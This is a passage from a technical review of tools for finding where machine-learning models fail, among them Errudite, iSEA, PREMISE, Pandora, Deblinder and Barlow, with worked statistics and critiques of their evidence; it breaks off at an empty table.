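Errudite can also test whether the distractors caused the 192 errors by applying a rewrite rule to the passages. A rewrite rule works like search-and-replace, except that it can refer to targets and kinds of words. Here, the rule replaces the model's wrong answer in the passage with "#". In the *Doctor Who* passage, "John Debney" becomes "#", and BiDAF answers the question again.

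After this change, BiDAF answered 91 of the 192 questions correctly (47%). On 56 (29%), it chose a different wrong answer, almost always another entity of the same type. On the other 45 (23%), it chose the same place in the passage as before, which now contained the meaningless "#".

In the 91 cases, the error depended on the words that the rule removed, but this doesn't show that their type misled the model. BiDAF gives each word in the passage a probability of starting the answer and another of ending it, and returns the stretch with the highest product. Removing the top candidate can make the next one the answer, whatever the reason for the first choice. BiDAF may have chosen Debney's name because it comes just before "created", which is also in the question. The 45 cases in which BiDAF chose the same place again suggest that the surrounding words matter too, since "#" is not an entity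 of any type. One could apply the same rule to errors in which the prediction has the wrong type. If about half of those also became correct, a shared type would explain little.

The test also needs a baseline, because almost any edit changes some answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Every answer in the distractor test starts out wrong, so even an irrelevant edit can fix errors but not cause them. This probably doesn't explain all 91 corrections, but rewording another part of the same passages would show how many to expect from any edit.

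A placeholder such as "#" can also make a passage unlike a model's training text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports this problem for a version of Google's Gemma model when important words were erased or replaced with neutral tokens. Replacements written by another language model avoided the problem. However, *Double Trouble* (2021) found that deleting a single token lowered the accuracy of text classifiers by only about 1 to 4 points, so small unnatural edits may do little harm. Newer tests often use a language model to rewrite the text. In *LIBERTy* (2026), some of the rewriting prompts also include an instruction to hold fixed any factor that influences both the property being changed and the rest of the text.

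Despite these weaknesses, a rewrite can correct a label that someone assigned by reading. Seo and colleagues attributed the "1641-1679" error to preprocessing, because BiDAF treats the two years as one token and can't return only the second. Wu and colleagues queried for similar cases and found 26 errors. They put spaces around the dashes in the 13 that contained them, and BiDAF got only 4 right, so preprocessing was not the only problem in the other 9.

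Later experiments have added distractors instead of removing them, which also shows how often a right answer becomes wrong. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed one document in the material that a language model used to answer questions, and the distracting versions consistently lowered its accuracy. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined the parts of five language models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, that attend to likely answers. When the question was about the capital of Germany, these parts attended strongly to a city such as Madrid even if the surrounding text had nothing to do with capitals. This is more direct evidence for the role of answer type than the BiDAF test, though it comes from different models. Irrelevant sentences with no competing answer also lowered accuracy, so answer type does not explain all distraction.

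### Ten versions of the same error type

The ten people in the user study had each developed between one and six question-answering models. In a 90-minute session, they first tried to reproduce two of Seo and colleagues' error types as queries over the whole validation set.

They were very confident in their queries for "imprecise boundaries", rating their accuracy 4.8 out of 5 on average, but the resulting groups covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors. One person's query allowed the prediction to be off by up to two tokens at each end and covered 22.1% of the errors. The query that covered 13.8% instead required an F1 score above 0.7 without an exact match. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated here from the tokens in the predicted and recorded answers. If the model predicts "1 to 7" instead of "articles 1 to 7", precision is 3/3 and recall is 3/4, so F1 is 0.86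 and both queries include the error. If the recorded answer is one word and the prediction adds two more, F1 is 0.5 and only the first query includes the error. The second query also includes predictions of a similar phrase from elsewhere in the passage, which the first does not.

Since everyone worked on the same errors, this spread comes entirely from the definitions. A larger hand-labelled sample would not remove it. *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD* (2018) also found many boundary errors in a separate analysis of BiDAF, but that agreement means little if the researchers defined boundary errors differently.

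The participants were less sure of their queries for errors that involve several sentences (2.8 out of 5). These queries covered 13.5% of the errors on average, compared with 2% in the original sample. Wu and colleagues wrote the query for paraphrase errors themselves, and the participants rated its accuracy 3.1. Six of the ten participants disagreed with Seo and colleagues' example. Some took "paraphrase" to mean that the passage words the question's content differently, and others took it to mean that the prediction is a reworded version of the right answer. Writing a query makes this difference visible, though it doesn't settle which meaning is right.

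The participants then explored BiDAF's errors freely. Each reported at least one finding, and the average was 2.1. One participant noticed that the model's answers to "why" questions were often too long, and replaced "why" with "what is the reason that" in 151 questions. The answers became shorter for 46 questions, but F1 improved for only 19. On average, participants rated the importance of their findings at 3.7 out of 5, their confidence in them at 4.0, and the ease of finding them compared with existing methods at 4.9. They rated the usefulness of the query language at 4.8 but that of the rewrite rules at only 3.6, and a few worried about side effects of the edits.

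These are people's opinions of their own findings after a single session. The study had no comparison group using a different tool. It also didn't check the findings on held-out data, a check that is as necessary for Errudite as for Manifold.

### What can go wrong with a query

Errudite leaves the search to its user, who has to suspect a problem before writing a query for it. The tool does offer some help. When the user highlights a piece of text, it suggests queries that match it, and ranks similar ones by

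score = error rate / |support − 0.5|.

The denominator is meant to avoid groups that are too small or that contain nearly everything, but it outweighs the error rate. A group that holds 45% of the questions and has BiDAF's base error rate of 0.32 scores 6.4, while a group that holds 1% of the questions and that the model always gets wrong scores only 2.0. The suggestions can therefore favour large groups with an ordinary error rate over small ones where the model fails.

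Wu (2022) acknowledges in *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction* that Errudite's hand-written filters depend heavily on the user's expertise and are prone to human error. As a partial remedy, Wu describes a later tool, Tempura, which generates templates from the questions themselves, such as "how rich is PERSON" from "how rich is Bill Gates". It then shows a selection of templates that represents the dataset, with the error rate for each, so users can notice groups they hadn't thought of.

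A query also depends on its taggers. If the entity tagger misses an unusual name, the question drops out of the entity group. BiDAF may well struggle with the same names. If so, the group loses some of its hardest questions, and BiDAF's accuracy on it looks too high. The recorded answers can be unreliable too. In the data on photographs, 29.9% of the model's errors were on questions that had received more than five different answers from people, and Wu and colleagues argue that these errors probably shouldn't count as mistakes.

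Some conditions are hard to express with taggers. A query can check whether a passage contains a person's name, but not whether it is sarcastic. Later tools use a language model to check conditions written in plain language. Errudite's code would now need updating because it requires Python 3.6, which has been out of support since 2021.

### Searching the words automatically

One way to search text without a hypothesis is to treat every word as a column that records whether the word is present, but this quickly produces thousands of columns. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021) tried to include Slice Finder in their comparison in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, but it didn't complete a single run within 12 hours.

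Yuan, Vig and Rajani (2022), in *iSEA*, present a tool that proposes such rules automatically. They object that Errudite's users must learn a query language and already know enough about the model to write useful queries. iSEA's attributes are phrases of one to three words and general properties such as the length of the text. It cuts each general property into low, medium and high values, at the 10th and 90th percentiles. The search then has four steps:

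1. iSEA trains a random forest of shallow trees to predict which texts the model gets wrong.
2. It keeps the attributes that the forest found useful, usually fewer than 500.
3. It computes the error rate for each of these attributes and for combinations of them, and keeps rules that match at least 5% of the texts and have an error rate above the base rate.
4. It reports a p-value or a confidence interval for each rule.

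The user can then read the matching texts, edit the rules, or group related words into a concept, such as female pronouns. iSEA doesn't correct the p-values for the number of rules, and like Slice Finder, it filters its candidates using the same errors it then tests.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate iSEA with two invented users working on real models and data. In one example, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It is 80% accurate on government documents, the kind it was trained on, but only 72% accurate on travel writing. The word "island" tops iSEA's list of phrases with high error rates, and only 15 training examples contained it. But the errors in this group have different causes. Avoiding one requires knowing that Milos is not in Africa, while avoiding another requires linking a financial centre with banks. The word "financial" appears more than 1,000 times in the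 training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain that second error. The "island" rule helps the user find errors worth reading, but doesn't identify their causes.

The evidence from real users is limited to three research engineers, who each tried iSEA in a 45-minute interview. All three managed to analyse a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, and two named the list of rules among the most useful features. Two also noticed possible mistakes in the recorded labels. One found some rules hard to interpret, such as those containing prepositions. The interviews didn't compare iSEA with Errudite or test whether the rules hold on new tweets.

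Hedderich and colleagues provide stronger evidence for their own method, PREMISE. It looks for words and combinations of words that shorten the description of the data when errors and successes are listed separately. Suppose a word occurs in 50 of 1,000 questions, and the model gets 100 of the questions wrong. Specifying which 50 questions contain the word takes log₂ C(1000, 50) = 282 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 25 of the 50 are errors, specifying those 25 among the 100 errors and the other 25 among the 900 successes takes only 239 bits. If just 5 are errors, as expected by chance, the total is 280 bits, and the 2 bits saved are fewer than the bits needed to describe the pattern. PREMISE can also treat words with related meanings as alternatives, as in "what" together with "color", "colors" or "colour".

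Hedderich and colleagues took a model that finds names in text and applied it to a dataset with a wider range of topics, where its F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.61. PREMISE found 190 patterns in the results. Further training on five new sentences for each of the top 50 patterns raised the score to 0.67, while training on random sentences raised it only to 0.62, so the patterns helped to choose useful training data. Some of the gain may come from learning the new dataset's labelling conventions, because several patterns reflected differences in how the two datasets label names. For instance, the patterns "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" came from Bible excerpts in which nobody had labelled the names.

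Rules made only of words ignore how the words relate to each other. Yuan and colleagues note that "not her best work" and "her best work, not to be missed" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. Such rules also can't express the distractor hypothesis, which concerns the types of the right and wrong answers, unless someone first adds those types as attributes. For questions about photographs, Hedderich and colleagues similarly added the right answers as attributes. They found that a model did well on "when" questions if the answer was "daytime" or "nighttime", but badly if it was "morning", "afternoon" or "evening".

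## Pandora: describing images with the help of crowd workers

iSEA and PREMISE can use the words of a text as attributes, but a photograph has no words, and single pixels mean little. In Pandora, which Nushi and colleagues introduced in *Towards Accountable AI*, crowd workers list what each photograph shows. Crowd workers are people who do small online tasks for a few cents each. They also inspect the intermediate results of the system under study, so a rule can refer to what happened inside the system as well as to what the photograph shows.

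### The captioning system

Nushi and colleagues tried Pandora on a program from Microsoft Research that writes one-sentence captions for photographs. Fang, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back*, describe its three components:

- The word detector examines regions of the image and estimates how likely each of 1,000 common caption words is to apply. The words include verbs and adjectives as well as nouns.
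- The language model arranges the detected words into sentences. It never receives the image. It learned from more than 400,000 captions which sequences of words are likely, and it passes on its 500 likeliest sentences.
- The reranker scores these sentences by their likelihood, their length and their similarity to the image, among other features, and returns the best one.

For one photograph, the detector gave its highest confidence scores to the words "snowboard", "snow", "man", "mountain" and "skis". The language model rated a sentence about a man on skis as more likely than one about a man flying through the air on a snowboard, but the reranker, which does use the image, chose the snowboard sentence.

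The system was among the winners of a 2015 captioning competition. In 34% of cases, human judges rated its captions as good as or better than captions written by people.

### What the workers did

Most of the labels come from an earlier study by the same group. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) ran the system on 1,000 random photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then did four kinds of task.

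| Output | What workers did | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final caption | rated it from 1 to 5 | $250 |
| Detector's word list | added and removed objects and activities | $450 |
| Language model's sentences | marked those that made no sense or were badly worded | $900 |
| Reranker's ten best captions | picked up to three that fitted the image | $250 |

The failure label comes from the ratings. A caption counts as satisfactory if most of the workers who judged it rated it 4 or 5. The corrected word lists describe each image. Workers included only things that a caption ought to mention, so the lists don't cover everything in the image.

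### Four views of the same failures

Pandora turns these answers, along with signals from the system itself, into four sets of attributes, which Nushi and colleagues call views.

| | From crowd workers | From the system |
|---|---|---|
| Content | objects and activities in the corrected list, and how many | objects and activities the detector reported, and how many |
| Component | precision and recall of the detector; share of sensible and fluent sentences; workers' choices among the top ten captions | average, spread, highest and lowest confidence of each component; its confidence in the final caption |

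If the detector reports ten objects, and workers remove four and add two, its precision is 6/10 and its recall is 6/8. The content views are meant to show when the system fails, and the component views are meant to show how it fails. The attributes from the system don't require workers, so they are also available for a new photograph while the system is running.

Pandora then takes three steps:

1. It clusters the images by their lists of objects. The algorithm starts with every image in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. This produces a hierarchy, so a user can later merge related clusters, such as snowboarding and skiing.
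2. It trains a decision tree in each cluster to predict from a view's attributes whether the caption is satisfactory. It also trains one general tree on all the images.
3. It ranks the attributes by their mutual information with the failure label, to catch useful ones that a tree left out.

Clustering images first makes sense if the same attribute means different things in different scenes. In the kitchen cluster, captions often failed when someone was standing. Nushi and colleagues looked at these images and concluded that people preferred captions that named a more specific activity, such as cooking. In a baseball cluster, captions were mostly wrong when the detector also reported a kite, whereas a kite reported on a beach might well be real.

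### Results on 1,000 photographs

Workers found 57.8% of the captions satisfactory. The table shows ten of the 30 clusters that Pandora built from the workers' lists. The "best guess" column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome in the cluster, calculated from the share of satisfactory captions.

| Cluster | Satisfactory | Best guess | Content tree | Component tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
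| baseball | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| kitchen | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.767 | 0.700 |
| waterfront | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.670 | 0.750 |
| snowboard | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.950 | 0.850 |
| man (phone, tie, hat) | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.675 | 0.842 |
| tennis | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| trains | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.833 |
| city scene | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.710 | 0.700 |
| vegetables | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
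| desk | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.867 | 0.733 |

The satisfactory share ranges from 45.5% to 100%, so the overall figure hides large differences between subjects. Nine of these ten clusters are above the overall rate of 57.8%, although Nushi and colleagues call the ten representative. Unless the "man" cluster is very large, the other 20 clusters together must fall below the overall rate, and most of the weakest subjects are probably among them.

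The general content tree predicted the outcome correctly for 59.7% of the images, barely more than the 57.8% from always guessing "satisfactory". Using a separate content tree for each cluster raised accuracy to 75.6%, but some of this gain comes from knowing the cluster alone. In the ten clusters shown, always guessing a cluster's most common outcome is right 71% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the content trees. The tree for snowboarding raises accuracy from 75% to 95%, while the one for trains doesn't improve it at all. In the vegetable cluster, every caption was satisfactory, so there were no failures to explain.

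These figures are imprecise because the 1,000 images are split into 30 clusters, with only about 33 images in each. At that size, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and the gain for snowboarding amounts to six or seven images. Small clusters also make it easy to find false rules. If 14 of a cluster's 33 images are failures, and a hundred words unrelated to failure each appear in five of the images, about one of those words will appear only in failures.

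Nushi and colleagues guarded against this by cross-validation, dividing each cluster into five parts and testing a tree on each part after training it on the other four. This gives a fair estimate of how well such trees predict. But it evaluates five different trees, each trained on part of the data, so it doesn't confirm any particular rule that a designer reads off the displayed tree. The rule about people standing in kitchens, for example, would still need a test on new kitchen photographs.

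A general tree worked better with component attributes, reaching 71.1% with those from workers. This is plausible because a rule about a component can apply to any subject. For example, in one tree based on the system's own signals, captions were more likely to fail if the detector's confidence in their words was 0.92 or lower. However, the most informative component attribute from workers was their satisfaction with the reranker's ten best captions. Those ten include the final caption, so this attribute partly repeats the failure label.

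### Cats that were not there

One of the most informative attributes from the system was whether the detector reported a cat. It reported one in 20% of the images, but only 3.8% contained one. That is about 200 reports for 38 cats, so at least 162 were false. Workers may have left out cats that were too unimportant for a caption, but this is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

"Photographs in which the detector reports a cat" is therefore a different slice from "photographs of cats". A colleague who took "cat" as a description of the content would collect more cat photographs, although most of the images in the slice show something else. An engineer who understood the rule would look for what the false reports have in common, or raise the detector's confidence threshold for cats.

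The same difference appears between clusters. When Pandora grouped images by the workers' lists, 80.0% of the captions in the baseball cluster were satisfactory, compared with 62.8% when it grouped them by the detector's lists. Nushi and colleagues infer that the captioning system does well on real baseball scenes, but that the detector also reports baseball words for other scenes. In the worst of the ten clusters they show from the detector's lists, only 32.1% of the captions were satisfactory. The most frequent words in that cluster were "dog", "cat", "man", "bear" and "bed".

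Even though the detector made many mistakes, its output was useful for predicting failure. With a tree for each cluster, attributes from the system predicted the outcome about as well as attributes from workers:

| Trees | Attributes from workers | Attributes from the system |
|---|---|---|
| One general content tree | 0.597 | 0.628 |
| One general component tree | 0.711 | 0.678 |
| Content trees for each cluster | 0.756 | 0.786 |
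| Component trees for each cluster | 0.747 | 0.780 |

The comparison is rough because the two columns use different clusters, but it suggests that a developer who only wants to predict failures does not need most of the paid work. People would still have to judge a sample of captions to supply the failure labels. With these predictions, the system could withhold a doubtful caption or ask a person for help.

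### Repairing a component and running the system again

The component views show which internal states accompany failure, but not whether improving a component would help. In their 2017 troubleshooting study, Nushi and colleagues tested this by replacing a component's output with the workers' corrected version, running the rest of the system on it, and having workers judge the new captions.

| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
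|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected repairs to the detector to help more than repairs to the reranker. The results suggest the opposite, though the test somewhat favours the reranker, because workers repair it by choosing the caption and other workers then judge their choice. Repairs to the reranker are also limited, since for 19.2% of the images most workers found no suitable caption among the top ten.

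Improving a component can even make the whole system worse. When workers corrected only the detector's list of activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly reported a computer. Removing that word made the caption less accurate, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a sentence about a person instead. An evaluation of the detector alone would show this correction only as higher precision.

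Pandora's ranking of component attributes broadly agrees with the results of the repairs. Satisfaction with the reranker's captions came first, the detector's precision on objects second, and whether the language model's sentences made sense fifth. But a designer couldn't have learned from the ranking that repairing the language model would gain only 1.5 percentage points.

The same question now arises for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They recommend returning the agent to an earlier point, changing one thing in its history, and letting it continue. Reading logs has also proved unreliable for finding where a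 failure began. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhang and others on failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best automatic method in that work identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Rerunning an agent is harder than rerunning a captioning system, because the program has to restore everything that could affect the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed sequence of actions. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 differed from the original at a tool failure rate of 5%, and 20 differed at a rate of 20%. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and all 24 runs matched once it was included.

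### When Pandora's assumptions fail

Pandora assumes that people can understand the inputs and the output of every component. This holds for the captioning system, whose components pass words and sentences to one another. A single neural network that turns pixels directly into a caption has no intermediate word list for workers to correct, so only the content views and perhaps a confidence score would remain. Nushi and colleagues leave such systems to future work. Ordinary crowd workers would also be of little help with inputs that require expertise, such as X-rays.

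The method also depends on paid labels. The full set of tasks cost up to $1.85 per image, so labeling 500 images in each of 30 clusters would cost up to $27,750. The object lists can be reused after the system is updated, but people have to judge the new captions and component outputs.

Labeling a public dataset once spreads the cost across everyone who uses it. For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators compared 50,000 validation images and 12,000 training images from ImageNet with typical images of the same class, and marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, lighting or texture. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then used the labels to examine 2,200 models. One popular model was 84% accurate overall, but unusual texture, objects blocking the view and unusual subtypes, such as rare breeds, were each about twice as common among its errors as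 in the whole set.

This saves money but limits what can be found, because a fixed list of 16 factors can't express "contains a dog collar". The annotators also marked pose and background for about 80% of the images. To get more informative groups, the researchers kept only the main factor for each image, so their analysis couldn't reveal combinations of factors.

Other methods replace workers' labels with features from a neural network, as Barlow does, or with tags written by another model. For tabular data, Microsoft's error-analysis tool, which lists the Pandora paper as related research, builds decision trees from the columns. *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (2021) gives an example in which the tool finds an error rate of 96.77% among married people with large capital gains and more than 12 years of education, compared with 23.65% overall. Some methods still depend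 on human labels. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which finds slices through the concepts a model uses in its predictions, requires complete and faithful annotations of those concepts.

Clustering can reveal failures, but it can also hide one that is spread across several clusters. Suppose the system fails on most photographs with an umbrella, and the sample has 30 of them, divided among clusters of beaches, streets and railway stations. Each cluster would then have too few for its tree to learn from. The general tree could find this failure, but with content attributes it performed little better than guessing.

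The distance between lists may also produce poor clusters. Pandora uses Euclidean distance. If each list is a row of zeros and ones, this is the square root of the number of words that appear in only one of the two lists. Two kitchens with ten objects each, seven of them shared, differ by six words. A photograph labelled only "man" and another labelled only "boat" differ by two, so they count as more similar than the kitchens. Images with short lists may therefore end up in the same cluster even if they share no words.

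People also have to agree on what counts as a failure. On average, 84.1% of the workers who judged a caption agreed with the majority. Agreement was lower for scenes with many objects, such as desks (78.6%), where people may differ about what a caption should mention. If 60% of all possible workers would call a caption satisfactory, a majority of five workers would call it unsatisfactory 32% of the time. The trees can't predict this random variation, so failures in a cluster with many borderline captions may seem to have no pattern. The labels also depend on the cut-off. For example, a caption rated 3 out of 5 currently counts as a failure, but would count as a success if the cut-off were lower.

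Even questions with supposedly definite answers can have this problem. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with corrected ones and found that the labels were least reliable for the same factors on which the best models did poorly. Some of the models' apparent weaknesses may therefore be errors in the labels.

### Reports from people who notice a failure

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), Cabrera, Druck and colleagues object that Pandora depends on its clustering algorithm to find meaningful groups. They propose asking people to explain in a sentence how or why a model failed. A person might write that the glasses in a photograph had thin frames, even if no one had defined thin frames as an attribute. The explanations could come from users who notice a failure, much as software users report bugs.

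The Deblinder tool extracts common phrases from the reports and places phrases with similar meanings close together on a map. A developer uses the map to form a hypothesis, then tests it by running the model on new images that fit the hypothesis or by editing an existing image, for example to darken the frames of a pair of glasses.

For their experiments, Cabrera and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to explain three known failures, and collected 163 reports on a model that detects eyeglasses and 55 on a captioning model. Ten practitioners, eight of them doctoral students, then explored the eyeglass reports. Seven suspected that the model failed on glasses with thin, clear or missing rims, and five suspected that it failed on dark or tinted lenses. In the captioning reports, workers often mentioned frisbees, because the model described many standing dogs as holding one.

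Reports of this kind cover only failures, so they can't establish the error rate on a slice. The model may be right about most people with clear frames. A worker's explanation can also be wrong. Perhaps the people with clear frames were also wearing them low on the nose, and the position caused the error. Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which is why Deblinder includes the two tests. But the developer chooses which new images to try, so the error rate on those images is only a rough estimate of the slice's error rate.

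Cabrera and colleagues also retrained the eyeglass model. They added 673 new images of the kinds suspected of causing failures, such as clear glasses and partly covered faces, and compared the result with that of adding 644 general images of people with and without glasses. The targeted images helped more at almost every training-set size, though the benefit shrank as the set grew. This supports the suspicions as a whole but doesn't show which were right.

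Volunteered reports also require a user who can tell that the output is wrong. A blind person who relies on automatic captions often can't, so the captioning system's most important failures might go unreported. One of the ten practitioners worked on a product that ran several models in sequence, where users could describe a failure but not identify which model caused it.

### Choosing which images to label

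Another way to reduce the cost is to label only the images most likely to reveal a pattern. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023) starts with a classifier and a collection of unlabeled images, and selects 25 images at a time for people to label. The method represents each image by an embedding, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from it. After each round, it raises the estimated chance of error for images close to known errors and lowers it for images close to correct predictions. Once it has confirmed a pattern, it also gives nearby images lower priority so that it searches elsewhere.

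Each batch has to balance following up suspected patterns against looking for new ones. The method combines two matrices,

L = ϑS + (1 − ϑ)P,

where S holds the similarity between each pair of images, P has the estimated values for single images on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ϑ is a weight between 0 and 1. It then looks for the batch whose part of L has the largest determinant. For two images with similarity s, the determinant at ϑ = 1 is 1 − s², which is 0.99 if s is 0.1 and 0.19 if s is 0.9, so the method prefers dissimilar images. At ϑ = 0, the determinant is the product of the two estimated values, so it prefers likely errors.

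Nguyen and Nguyen tested this on 15 datasets of about 6,000 images each. After people had labelled 20% of the images, the four versions that gave some weight to likely errors had found between 24% and 33% of the failure patterns on average, compared with 6% for random selection and 7% for the version that selected only for variety. This is a substantial improvement, but even the best version missed about two-thirds of the patterns.

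The test also favours the method, because it defines patterns by closeness in the same embedding that guides the search. A pattern is a set of at least ten misclassified images linked as near neighbours. This definition leaves out correctly classified images, so a pattern can lie in a region where the model is usually right. The method also selects likely errors, so the share of errors among the labelled images overstates the error rate. An analyst would still need to describe the pattern and measure its error rate on a random sample of matching images.

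If the analyst already has a slice in mind, people can label which inputs belong to it instead. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise slices of online comments and asked for labels where the classifier was least certain. For comments grouped by readers' "disagree" reactions, 250 of a possible 12,504 labels were enough to reach 85.8% accuracy, though if the slice held only a fifth of the comments, always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, were easier to learn than those based on readers' reactions, probably because the comments in them share more words.

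## Barlow: taking attributes from a neural network

ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images in each. Paying crowd workers to annotate these images could cost about $2.4 million at Pandora's top price of $1.85 per photograph. People may also leave out attributes that matter to a model. Few would mention the horizontal edge at the base of a table lamp, yet one classifier gets 34% of all table-lamp photographs wrong, and 73% of those in which a feature that responds to this edge is weak.

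Singla and colleagues therefore take the attributes from a neural network. Their method, Barlow, runs each image through a second network, treats the values of that network's internal units as the columns of a table, and searches the columns with a decision tree. They named the method after Horace Barlow, a psychologist who studied how single nerve cells relate to perception.

The Barlow paper divides earlier work by type of data, with Slice Finder and Manifold for tables, Errudite for text and Pandora for images. The division is loose, since one of Manifold's worked examples was about horror stories, and DivExplorer later searched speech recordings.

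### A network trained against small changes

A change too small to see can make an ordinary image classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial training is a common defence. For each training image, an algorithm looks for the small change that raises the loss most, and the network then learns from the changed image. The objective is

min_θ E [ max ℓ(h_θ(x′), y) ], where the maximum is over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ.

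Here x is an image, y is its label, θ is the network's adjustable numbers, h_θ(x′) is the network's output for an altered image x′, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum finds the image with the highest loss within a distance ρ of the original. The outer minimum adjusts the network to reduce the loss on these images. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, and Singla and colleagues use a network trained with ρ = 3. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values between 0 and 1 for each pixel, this allows a change of about 0.008 in every value, or about two of the usual 256 brightness levels.

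A network trained in this way is called robust, and its units are easier to visualise. One way to visualise a unit is to alter an image step by step to raise the unit's value. In an ordinary network, this usually produces faint noise, because patterns invisible to people are enough to raise the value. Adversarial training penalises reliance on such patterns, so raising a unit's value in a robust network tends to require a visible change, such as added fur or stripes. Singla and colleagues compared pictures from both kinds of network for five classes and found those from the robust network much clearer, though they didn't test this comparison on other people.

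### From features to rules

Barlow has five steps:

1. It runs every image through a robust ResNet-50, a widely used type of image network, and records the 2,048 values in the last layer before the class scores. These values are the features.
2. It groups the images by class, using either the true label or the model's prediction. In the group labelled "purse", the errors are purses that the model missed. In the group predicted as "purse", they are other objects that it mistook for purses.
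3. Within a group, it keeps the 20 features that have the most mutual information with the failure label.
4. It trains a decision tree, at most three levels deep, to predict the failure label from these features.
5. It keeps the leaves whose error rate exceeds the group's base error rate by more than δ and whose error coverage is above τ. In the experiments, δ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2.

The model under study doesn't have to be robust. Many of the examples use features from the robust ResNet-50 to examine the errors of an ordinary one. In these cases the features describe the images, but the ordinary model may not compute anything similar.

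The third step ranks features one at a time, so it can discard two features that predict errors only in combination, like the columns in DivExplorer's artificial table.

### Three ways to picture a feature

An engineer cannot interpret a rule such as "feature 1456 is below 0.3641" without knowing what the feature responds to. Barlow provides three visual aids for working this out.

The first is the set of images with the highest values of the feature. These images often have several things in common. In one example they all show sky, water and ground, and any of the three could be the reason for the high values.

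The second is a heatmap. Each feature is the average of a grid of values, one for each region of the image. Barlow rescales this grid to run from 0 to 1 and stretches it over the image, so the bright areas show where the feature is active. In the example, the bright areas are on the ground.

The third aid, the feature attack, changes the image to increase the feature's value. In photographs of monkeys, the heatmaps highlighted the body in one image, the tail in another and the face in a third. The attack exaggerated the limbs and tail, which suggested that the feature responds to them. The attack takes 500 steps and allows a total change of 500, which is more than the distance between an all-black and an all-white image of the usual size. The limit therefore has no practical effect, and the attack can produce patterns far stronger than those in any real photograph.

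### Average leaf error rate

The ordinary ResNet-50 is wrong on 30.85% of the images labelled "purse". A decision tree with a single split divides these images by feature 1456, which appears to respond to buckles. The leaf where the feature is below 0.3641 has an error rate of 41.79% and contains 64.09% of the errors.

The leaf's errors make up 0.6409 × 0.3085 = 0.198 of all purse images. Since the model fails on 41.79% of the leaf's images, the leaf holds 0.198 / 0.4179, or about 47%, of the purse images. The other 53% contain the remaining errors, which are 0.3591 × 0.3085 = 0.111 of all purse images, so their error rate is about 21%. The model therefore fails about twice as often when the buckle feature is weak.

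Neither leaf has an error rate above 0.5. If the tree had to predict errors, it would call every purse image correct and catch none of them, so its precision and recall would be useless as measures of quality. Singla and colleagues instead use the average leaf error rate (ALER), which weights each leaf's error rate by its error coverage:

ALER = Σ error rate × error coverage.

For purses, ALER is 0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.21 × 0.3591 = 0.343. This is the expected error rate of the leaf that a randomly chosen misclassified purse falls in. The coverages add up to 1, so ALER is a weighted average of the leaves' error rates, and at least one leaf has an error rate that high.

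The gain over the base rate, here 0.035, equals the variance of the leaf error rates across images divided by the base rate. A variance can't be negative, so even a split on random numbers will usually raise ALER a little on the data used to grow the tree. A small gain is therefore not evidence of a failure mode.

Singla and colleagues also rank leaves by their contribution to ALER, which they call the importance value. It is 0.27 for purses with a weak buckle feature and 0.08 for the others. This ranking can favour a leaf just because it is large. For example, if the base error rate is 30% and a tree has two leaves, a leaf with 12% of the images and an error rate of 65% covers 26% of the errors and has an importance of 0.17. The other leaf has an error rate of 25% but an importance of 0.19, so it ranks first even though the model does better there than average.

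### Spurious and overemphasised features

The table shows some of the rules that Barlow found for the ordinary ResNet-50. The descriptions are Singla and colleagues' interpretations of the pictures, and the shares of images can be calculated from the other columns.

| Group | Condition | Share of images | Base error rate | Slice error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
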